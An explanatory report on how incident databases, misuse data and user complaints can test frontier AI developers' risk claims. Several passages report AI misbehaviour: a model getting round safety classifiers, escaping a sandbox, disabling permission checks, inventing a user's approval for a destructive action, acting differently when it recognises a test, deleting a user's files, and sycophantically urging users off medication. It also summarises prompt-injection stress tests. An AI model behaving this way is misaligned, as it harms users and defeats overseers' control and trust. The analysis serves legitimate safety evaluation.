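# Using incident reports and misuse data to test AI developers' risk claims

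## What do developers claim about risk, and what evidence could contradict them?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and publish documents about how dangerous those models are. A company usually tests a model before release, decides which protections to add, and then makes risk claims, for example that harmful behaviour is rare or that a filter against weapons questions works. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from tests that the company ran itself, before many people had used the model.

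Once people use an AI system, more evidence about its risks builds up. Users complain, researchers log failures in databases, companies ban criminals who abused their products, and some laws require developers to report accidents. This evidence might show that a developer underestimated the risk, but that depends a good deal on what the developer claimed, because a fact that contradicts one claim may be consistent with another.

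### Where the claims appear

A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1 and runs to more than 200 pages, with chapters on topics including weapons knowledge, hacking and honesty. Anthropic offers the same model to the general public as Fable, with extra safeguards, and to vetted organisations as Mythos, with fewer. A risk report covers all of a company's models at once and is published on its own schedule. The developer uses it to argue how much catastrophic risk the models pose as a group, then states in each later system card whether the new model changes that conclusion.

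Each document is based on a voluntary safety policy. Anthropic's, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits the company to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings. One threshold concerns a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon.

Risk reports are a recent invention. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025 as practice for duties that the policy might later impose. The report covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. It rates the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an independent organisation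 that evaluates AI models.

### Why outsiders cannot take the claims on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether these claims are accurate. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough information to tell whether the result applies in other settings or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Publishing more would only partly help, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Developers sometimes give outside testers access, but under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

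Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors with secure access to non-public information, like those in corporate finance, so that AI companies stop "grading their own homework". They set out four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. They warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the models and the software around them.

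METR's experience suggests that access to non-public material matters. Anthropic argued in its 2026 risk reporting that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR examined that argument with the help of non-public material and found, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This does not show that the risk was high, since a badly supported conclusion can still be true. But a reader of the public text is poorly placed to make this sort of check.

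A developer may also leave evidence out, possibly for good reasons. Before publishing the September system card, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal chat channels and asked it to review the chapter on alignment. The review was favourable on accuracy but had reservations about selection, including that the chapter did not individually describe two further observations of worrying behaviour. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe them and that it found them less concerning than the case it did report. That may well be right, but nobody outside can check it. The writer Mowshowitz, commenting on the company's August 2026 report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured on the presumption that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst.

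A model may recognise a test and behave differently, so even a candid developer's test results may not reflect how the model behaves in real use. Anthropic's automated audit of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, includes an inspection of the model's internal workings. In 43% of the audit transcripts, that inspection linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. That is hard to determine from tests alone, but observing real use might settle it.

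### Incidents, misuse and deployment

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted outside the limits set for it. Some laws and databases use narrower or broader definitions. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, so it excludes harmful acts that nobody asked the model for.

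A case from the September system card shows that classifying an event as an "incident" or a "near miss" can take judgement. One of Anthropic's outside partners was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model. The model could send code to a compiler outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it exploited a flaw in this arrangement to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach. Nothing outside the test changed and nobody was harmed, but the event is an incident because the model crossed a limit. It may also be a near miss, since the same flaw could in theory have let the model run arbitrary code. The partner called the case borderline, and Anthropic rated its severity low. The partner then searched further and found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same thing.

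The distinction between misuse and unrequested harm matters because developers use it to set the scope of their claims. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, excludes both honest mistakes and intentional misuse. If a gang had used the model for extortion, the case would not have contradicted the assessment's conclusion, though it might have contradicted claims about the filters that should have stopped the gang.

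Deployment means any real use of a model, including use inside the company that built it; public deployment means use by customers only. Internal use is extensive. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training and security before the company offered it to a small set of customers. Some models may never be released to customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) described an internal model, apparently more powerful than the best that Anthropic sold, which the company did not plan to release. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a model no outsider uses can cause harm. If such a model plants a fault in its developer's code, there will be no customers to report it.

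### Rate claims and the denominator

A rate claim states how often a model does something. In September, Anthropic reported results from automated monitoring of its internal traffic. Fable 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers, which screen a model's actions and block dangerous ones, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). In fewer than 0.001%, it had planned to launch more copies of an AI agent with permission checks switched off. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had also put the rate of attempts to get around restrictions below 0.01%.

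Individual cases can be alarming. In one, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 quoted the user giving it in words the user had never written. But Anthropic derived its figure partly from this case, so the case cannot refute the figure. Only a count of such events, relative to the amount of use in which they occurred, can do that.

Suppose a developer claims that its model misbehaves in at most one session in 10,000, and that people run 100 million sessions. The claim then leaves room for

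100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000 events.

If a developer claims that a model fails in at most one in 10,000 sessions, 100 million sessions should produce no more than about 10,000 failures. One shocking case, or even a hundred, would not contradict that claim. Fifty thousand confirmed cases would, because the true rate would then be at least one in 2,000, five times the claimed maximum. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap. If failures are independent, a count that should average 10,000 will typically differ from it by about 100, the square root of the average. Real failures tend to cluster, since one software fault can produce thousands of them, so a count of 11,000 would be weaker evidence than this formula suggests. If the 50,000 cases came from 10 billion sessions instead, the confirmed rate would be one in 200,000, well below the claimed maximum. A rising number of incidents therefore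 means little unless we know how fast use grew.

The same conduct can seem rarer or more common depending on whether its rate is given per completion or per session. An agent working through a long task may produce a hundred completions in one session. If the conduct occurs in 0.01% of completions (one in 10,000), with the cases spread evenly, about 1% of such sessions (one in a hundred) would contain at least one case.

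Anthropic's figures cover only traffic inside the company, including transcripts of tests, so incidents among customers cannot directly contradict them. They count only what an automated system flagged, so they miss anything it fails to recognise. The passage that reports the percentages does not give the total number of completions, which an outsider would need to turn a list of confirmed cases into a comparable percentage. Someone with access to the same transcripts could refute the figures most directly by recounting and finding substantially more cases.

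### Safeguard claims

A safeguard claim is a claim that a protection is in place and works. Anthropic made one when it released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company can offer the model to everyone because of its strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic otherwise reserves the same underlying model for approved organisations, so the case for public release depends heavily on this claim.

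Whether a protection is in place is nearly a yes-or-no question, so a single fact can settle it. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In its August risk report, it disclosed that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This fact alone would disprove any claim that the classifiers covered all use in that period, whatever the total number of conversations and even if no contractor had asked about a pathogen. Whether the gap led to harm is a separate question. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap without Anthropic's disclosure.

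How well a protection works depends on the attacker, as Anthropic's tests against prompt injection show. In such an attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker and gave it 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With Anthropic's detectors switched on, 2.05% of the attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same kind of defence in the same scenarios, 12.80% of its attempts succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, with conditions more favourable to the attacker than real ones would be.

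A single successful attack would contradict the claim that nobody can bypass a safeguard, but developers seldom make that claim. To contradict the weaker claim that attacks rarely succeed, a critic needs to know how many people tried. The most damaging evidence would be a bypass that unskilled people can repeat at will, especially if it gives them the help the safeguard is meant to withhold.

The wording of a claim also affects what evidence could contradict it. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 (a jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards). If somebody discovered one the following week, the statement would still accurately describe what the company had found, but it would no longer be reassuring.

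### Catastrophe claims and the likelihood ratio

A catastrophe claim is a claim that the chance of mass death or comparable damage is low. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It has since raised its rating for this kind of risk to "low", citing recent incidents. Only a catastrophe, or something close to one, would contradict such a claim outright, and by then the correction would be of little use. The absence of a catastrophe so far only weakly supports the claim. Most of the useful evidence is indirect and consists of lesser events that would be more likely if the danger were greater than the developer believes.

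The likelihood ratio measures how much such an event should count. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true. For illustration, suppose investigators catch a model altering its own activity logs, and a discovery like this had a 40% chance of occurring within a year if the developer had understated the risk and a 5% chance if the developer was right. The ratio is 40 ÷ 5 = 8. A reader who had put the chance of understatement at one in five, or odds of 1 to 4, should now put the odds at 8 to 4, a probability of about 67%. A reader who began at 1% should move only to about 7.5%, though the two readers can agree on how strong the evidence was.

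By the same arithmetic, a single shocking case is weak evidence about whether the claimed rate is right. In the example of 100 million sessions, at least one such case is nearly certain whether the true rate is the claimed one or five times that. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so the case gives almost no reason to favor either rate.

Developers also treat the absence of warning signs as evidence of safety. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that people had used its earlier models widely, including for high-stakes work. If any of those models had consistently pursued harmful goals, warning signs would probably have appeared, and none had. The strength of this argument depends on how well a harmful model can hide. If a harmful model had a 90% chance of showing warning signs, the chance of seeing none would be 10%,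 compared with close to 100% for a harmless model. The absence of signs would then favour the developer's claim by a ratio of about 10 to 1. If a harmful model had only a 10% chance of showing signs, the ratio would fall to about 1.1 to 1, and their absence would be very weak evidence.

Anthropic granted in its April update that a model might decide never to risk getting caught, but judged this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6. It also gave the argument from experience less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability than earlier releases. An incident in which a model successfully concealed its actions would therefore count against the claim as misconduct, and would also weaken every inference the developer had drawn from seeing no misconduct.

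All of these calculations require an estimate of how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and a word like "low" does not provide one. One reader may take it to mean one chance in a thousand per year, while another may take it to mean one in twenty. Both readings are compatible with one sandbox escape, or even ten. The April update does contain a figure, but for a different part of the argument. Anthropic gave priority to harmful actions that could greatly raise the likelihood of later disasters, for example by making a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. This figure specifies the size of the effect that worried the company, but not the starting probability to which the 50% applies or the probability that "very low" stands for.

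The premises behind a risk rating are often better to test than the rating itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on a chain of verbal claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. These claims are also vague, but they describe things that someone could observe. If a model kept a forbidden activity going for weeks under the company's own monitoring, that would be strong evidence against the claim about covert capabilities, even if nobody had been harmed and the headline rating had not changed.

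In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still "low", but complained that such assessments ultimately come down to "vibes". On biological weapons, he asked what higher test score would have led Anthropic to declare its next threshold crossed. It is easier to see what the two sides disagree about when a developer commits to a number. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research partly because, it said, it had not observed a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI. By November, METR had estimated a speed-up of roughly 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. Mowshowitz could set that estimate against Anthropic's decision to keep the next model below the threshold as well.

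## What can public incident databases show?

Anyone can look up AI incidents in public databases without access to a developer's systems. These databases rely mostly on news reports and include incidents as different as fatal car crashes and faked celebrity videos. Whether they can be used to check a developer's risk claims depends on how events come to be included.

### From event to entry

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, McGregor (2026), dates the work to late 2018 and says it was modelled on aviation, which became safe by archiving and studying its accidents. The database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system, so editors do not have to establish that the system caused the harm.

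An entry usually begins when somebody reads an article and submits it. Editors decide whether the event fits the definition, then merge reports of the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors made 4,932, or 84%. Most contributors send in what they happen to read, so the database's coverage depends heavily on what a small group reads. The paper reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026. The yearly count stayed under 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

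It is often unclear what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that some car crashes have their own entries, while a single entry covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Dutch officials relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of benefit fraud. An editor could record that as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

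*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, compiles this database almost entirely automatically. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD takes the roughly 1,000 daily events that concern AI, and a small language model discards those that look irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The models also label each article, and if those labels differ from the event's label, the event takes the most common article label. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles, and the software then checks whether the event matches an existing entry.

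In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The AI Incident Database held less than a tenth as many, but the gap reflects different methods and definitions at least as much as better coverage by the OECD. The OECD does not independently verify the reports. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage will probably become a separate entry. A death, the lawsuit over it and the settlement could therefore be counted as three events.

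The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents and cautions that trends in the data are only indicative. Because the tracker collects no events of its own, it has every gap in the underlying database and cannot independently confirm what the database appears to show.

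The AIAAIC repository is broader than the AI Incident Database because it also accepts "controversies" about AI. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that AIAAIC held 905 entries in May 2024, while the AI Incident Database held 657. Their entries have different fields, which makes the two databases hard to combine. Researchers also maintain specialised lists of political deepfakes and AI lawsuits, and METR keeps a scored list of incidents involving AI agents.

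In 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations actively gathering incident reports from the public. It recommended adding mandatory and voluntary reporting by companies, and warned that inconsistent data might not support statistical analysis. Two years later, McGregor wrote that the hoped-for network of companies and governments sharing incidents had not formed. Companies know the most about their own failures, but a written record of harm could help someone sue them. The public databases still depend mainly on journalists.

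### What the entries are about

Much of the AI Incident Database concerns people who deliberately used AI to do harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, an earlier version of the tracker's breakdown, attributes 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025 to malicious actors. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 (77%) of the 426 incidents attributed to malicious actors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also finds that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, while the share that stems from a system's lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025.

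Few of these entries bear on what frontier developers claim about catastrophic risk. The tracker labels about half of all incidents as intentional, and Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview, for instance, does not cover intentional misuse. Entries about intentional incidents might still contradict a safeguard claim, but only if they identify the model, and often they do not. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate their owner, Meta, without identifying the tool the scammers used.

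A database entry may also name a model that played no part in the harm. In November 2026, the OECD's software logged a data breach at Anthropic's Claude service as an AI incident. An outside security firm had exploited a flaw in third-party software, exposing data from more than 100 Korean corporate accounts, so the breach is not evidence of how the model behaves.

The breakdowns also depend on difficult judgements. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same 10 incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level that each system would have under the EU's AI Act, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Large disagreements lowered the score more than small ones.

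The reviewers then settled their differences, and the team compared eight language models' answers with the agreed labels. Several models matched or beat the human score on severity, although the human score was low. Four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications in the study. But the team had developed those clarifications using the same 10 incidents, so the improvement may not hold for other incidents.

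Relabelling may already have changed the published figures. The earlier breakdown put 35% of incidents (426) in the EU law's "high risk" category, so the dataset must have held about 1,200 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now puts 26% of 1,600 incidents in that category, or about 415. Unless almost none of the nearly 400 newer incidents was high risk, the labels on some older ones have probably changed. The fall in the percentage could easily reflect relabelling rather than AI incidents becoming less serious.

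### When a risk report becomes an entry

The OECD monitor includes an entry on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*. Its AI-written summary covers the internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, and attributes that decision to increased concern about misalignment and cybersecurity. The summary also mentions "recent internal cyber incidents" and a warning about the accelerating automation of AI research. The software labelled the event a hazard on the grounds that harm was plausible but had not yet occurred.

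The OECD entry is good evidence that Anthropic published a risk report and that the press covered it. But its information about the risk came from Anthropic, so citing the entry alongside the report adds no independent evidence about that risk.

The label is not much help either. The OECD's definition of an incident requires harm, so internal cyber incidents that harmed nobody would not qualify. But the entry does not describe those incidents. The software classified the announcement as a whole, and its stated reasoning does not mention them. The summary also omits the eleven-month gap in the coverage of Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, which the same report disclosed.

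The entry is almost no evidence of whether the developer's risk rating is too low. A prominent developer that publishes a worrying report will probably attract press coverage, and therefore a database entry, whether its rating is too low or accurate, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Counting hazards by company could even mislead, because a developer that discloses its problems would accumulate more recorded hazards than one that doesn't.

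Other entries from the same week in November 2026 show how broad the monitor's coverage is. The hazards included a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. One entry classified as an incident was a survey about American workers whose employers had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. The summary of a police warning from Hyderabad mentions significant financial fraud, yet the software classified the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred. The monitor measures media coverage, which fits the OECD's description of it as an "automated media discourse monitor".

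### Why a rising count does not show a rising risk

Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts mix up three quantities. Their point can be put as a rough formula:

number of entries = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that become entries.

Entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If AI use had doubled while the share of harms entered in the database stayed the same, harms per use would have fallen by about 22%. The same increase in entries would have occurred if use and harms per use had stayed flat and the share of harms entered had risen by 55%. The count alone cannot distinguish these cases.

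Atherton acknowledged to Booth that growing media scrutiny explains part of the rise. Attention is also uneven. For a harm to reach a database, somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The people running the database then have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. An American chatbot's shocking reply easily meets all these conditions. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Perhaps no single victim has the resources to bring a case, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern. Stanford HAI likewise notes that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases.

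The OECD has tried to adjust for the growth in AI news. In a January talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all detected AI-related events was stable. By November, the OECD was reporting on its website that the share had fallen. This helps to correct alarm over the raw totals, but the share is measured against news, whereas a developer's rate claim concerns use. More stories about AI companies' share prices would lower the percentage without making any model safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) has the same limitation. It groups reports into 14 themes and tracks which are gaining or losing relative coverage, so a theme can decline because journalists have turned to other topics.

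The rules for inclusion change too. The OECD switched to its current language-model method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match. According to McGregor, the AI Incident Database is still refining its criteria. Its editors also keep adding incidents from past years. A chart drawn today may therefore show a different total for 2024 than one drawn a year ago.

Both databases show a sharp rise, but Mengesha and colleagues think the two likely draw on substantially overlapping news sources, though they do not estimate the overlap. If the same burst of coverage accounts for both rises, the databases' agreement is not independent confirmation.

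The same researchers compared what the databases show about how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. They used a language model to search each database for matching entries. In the OECD monitor, matches rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of the apparent increase came from the way the monitor creates entries.

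The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries about broad patterns, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Counting entries would miss the scale of the problem, but adding up the harms they describe makes the total depend on one or two very rough estimates.

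To get a rate, the researchers had to look outside the databases. OpenAI had published the share of weekly users whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15%, along with test results showing how often its models responded badly in difficult cases. The researchers applied these figures to estimates of total American chatbot use:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
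| Relevant conversations | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | about 33% |

On these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. The researchers gave a 59% probability that use grew while risk per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. They considered the trend unclassifiable in the remaining 32%. These probabilities depend on rough judgements about how far off each estimate might be.

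The example shows why raw counts shouldn't be read as risk, but it is a poor model for testing OpenAI's own claims because OpenAI supplied both the prevalence of these conversations and the rate of bad responses. If the company's tests made its newer models look safer than they were in real use, the estimated decline would be too large. The researchers also assumed that users and models on other platforms behaved like OpenAI's, which becomes more of a problem as OpenAI's market share shrinks.

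### What a single entry can establish

The databases are more useful for checking whether something has happened at all. In November 2026, for example, the OECD logged Australia's plan for an AI regulator, which followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a health department website in June. If a developer claimed that its agents had never broken into anyone else's systems, one confirmed case like this would refute the claim. The OECD does not verify its entries, so confirmation would have to come from the government, the company or a technical investigation, and the entry is useful for finding that evidence.

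The databases are much less useful for showing that something has not happened. A well-documented entry could contradict Anthropic's premise that its earlier models had shown no warning signs of harmful goals. But the lack of such an entry would add little support for the premise, because journalists might never hear about a model that hid its actions well.

A database can also show the minimum amount of harm, once someone has removed duplicates and unfounded allegations. That minimum is usually far too low to contradict a developer's claimed failure rate. A system that fails once in 10,000 sessions can still fail thousands of times, whereas the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025 across all developers and every kind of AI system. Some entries cover thousands of harms, but the counts in those entries are often the least certain.

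Developers and outside testers can learn more from the details of a case than from the total number of cases. In November 2026, the OECD's software recorded that Claude had deleted a year's worth of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a routine editing task. The files were recoverable, and one accident is almost no evidence of how often Claude deletes things it should keep. But testers could recreate the situation by giving the model access to a folder of valuable files, asking for a small edit, and repeating the task thousands of times with different files and instructions. They would then know both the number of deletions and the number of attempts.

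## Can user complaints reveal harm that a developer's testing missed?

Journalists never hear about many AI failures, so incident databases don't record them. Users can still complain to the developer, on social media or to a government agency. In April 2025, complaints helped expose a fault in OpenAI's ChatGPT that the company's pre-release checks had not stopped.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI updated its personality and helpfulness every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before each update. Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat and personality. The company's own experts also talked to the model, which staff called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a release, but they focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide.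 Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people rate and use them.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals score the replies a model writes during training, and high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Besides flattery, the sycophancy included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

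The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company relied on the users' ratings despite the testers' unease.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe how users then complained online that the model had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and had endorsed conspiracy theories, including that the earth is flat. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation.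 On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The complaints' contribution is a little uncertain. Dai and colleagues call user feedback essential to the discovery, while OpenAI lists it among several signals it was monitoring that weekend. Some of the most striking posts came from people trying to provoke the model, so we cannot tell from the posts how often ordinary users got a dangerous reply. But OpenAI confirmed the fault, which makes the case unusually good evidence that real use can expose faults that tests miss.

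User feedback also helped cause the fault. A person who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up is judging one message, but the damage may become clear only after many messages, or to a relative who reads them later. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. High user ratings therefore do not show that a model is good for users.

The complaints contradicted OpenAI's private judgement that the model was fit to release, rather than a published risk claim, because the company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block launches over behavioural problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

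### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Dai and colleagues point out that social media brings up only the kinds of problem that can go viral. Anyone can complain to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, whether or not their problem would spread online. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* is based on a public-records request for complaints about ChatGPT. The FTC had received 93 in about a year, up to the summer of 2025. They included trouble cancelling subscriptions, scams by fake ChatGPT sites, and bad advice that allegedly left one user with a sick dog and another with burning skin.

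The complaints about mental health were more serious. A mother in Utah reported that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. A user in Virginia in their early 60s described weeks of conversation about murder investigations and assassination threats, and reported staying awake for more than 24 hours in fear. Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed identifying details.

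At least four of the complaints that Gizmodo printed, including the one from Utah, describe events before OpenAI's sycophantic April update, and others date from June and July, well after the company had withdrawn it. If the complaints are accurate, the update was not the only source of this kind of harm, and restoring the earlier version would not have ended it. OpenAI's quick response in April could then have made the problem look closer to solved than it was.

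FedScoop, a news site covering US government technology, made a separate request. Its *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The two collections probably overlap, so adding their totals could count some complaints twice. Many complaints have little to do with how a model behaves. Customers objected to usage limits and absent support staff, and some had confused xAI with unrelated cryptocurrency services. The records, which FedScoop published as *Responsive Complaints* (2025), also contain allegations that OpenAI kept data it claimed to have deleted.

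Some users complained because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o. One reported shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat after losing access, and said a psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. So a developer can draw complaints by letting people become attached to a model, and then more by removing it. A rise in complaints after a change therefore does not show whether the change made the product safer.

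### How many users show signs of a crisis?

With hundreds of millions of users, 93 complaints could reflect a few isolated failures or a widespread problem that few people reported to the FTC. OpenAI supplied some of the missing context in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show certain signs of distress. That month the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The shares then convert as follows:

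| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows together would overstate the total. OpenAI counted the 560,000 by possible symptoms, which people might show while asking about anything. Windows Central wrongly described them as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help.

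OpenAI describes these estimates as initial and warns that small changes in method could alter them considerably. Because the signs are rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector catches 180 of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, or about 500 people. It would flag 680 people per million, roughly the 0.07% that OpenAI reported, and nearly three-quarters of them would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives but does not say how many. The detector could also miss people, which would lower the estimate.

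The estimates indicate roughly how many vulnerable people a bad reply could reach, but even an exact count would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, and they would appear in the figures even if every reply they received were excellent. Showing that a chatbot contributed to a particular crisis requires evidence of causation, which is also at issue in the lawsuits over users' deaths.

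The complaints describe what a bad reply might look like, which the estimates do not, but they don't show how often such replies occur. If 1% of the 560,000 people had received advice like that alleged in Utah, that would be 5,600 people in a single week. The small number of FTC complaints therefore gives very little reassurance.

A later figure suggests that such conversations are common among young people. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. This figure counts people who sought advice, most of whom were presumably not in a crisis, so it cannot be used to update OpenAI's percentages.

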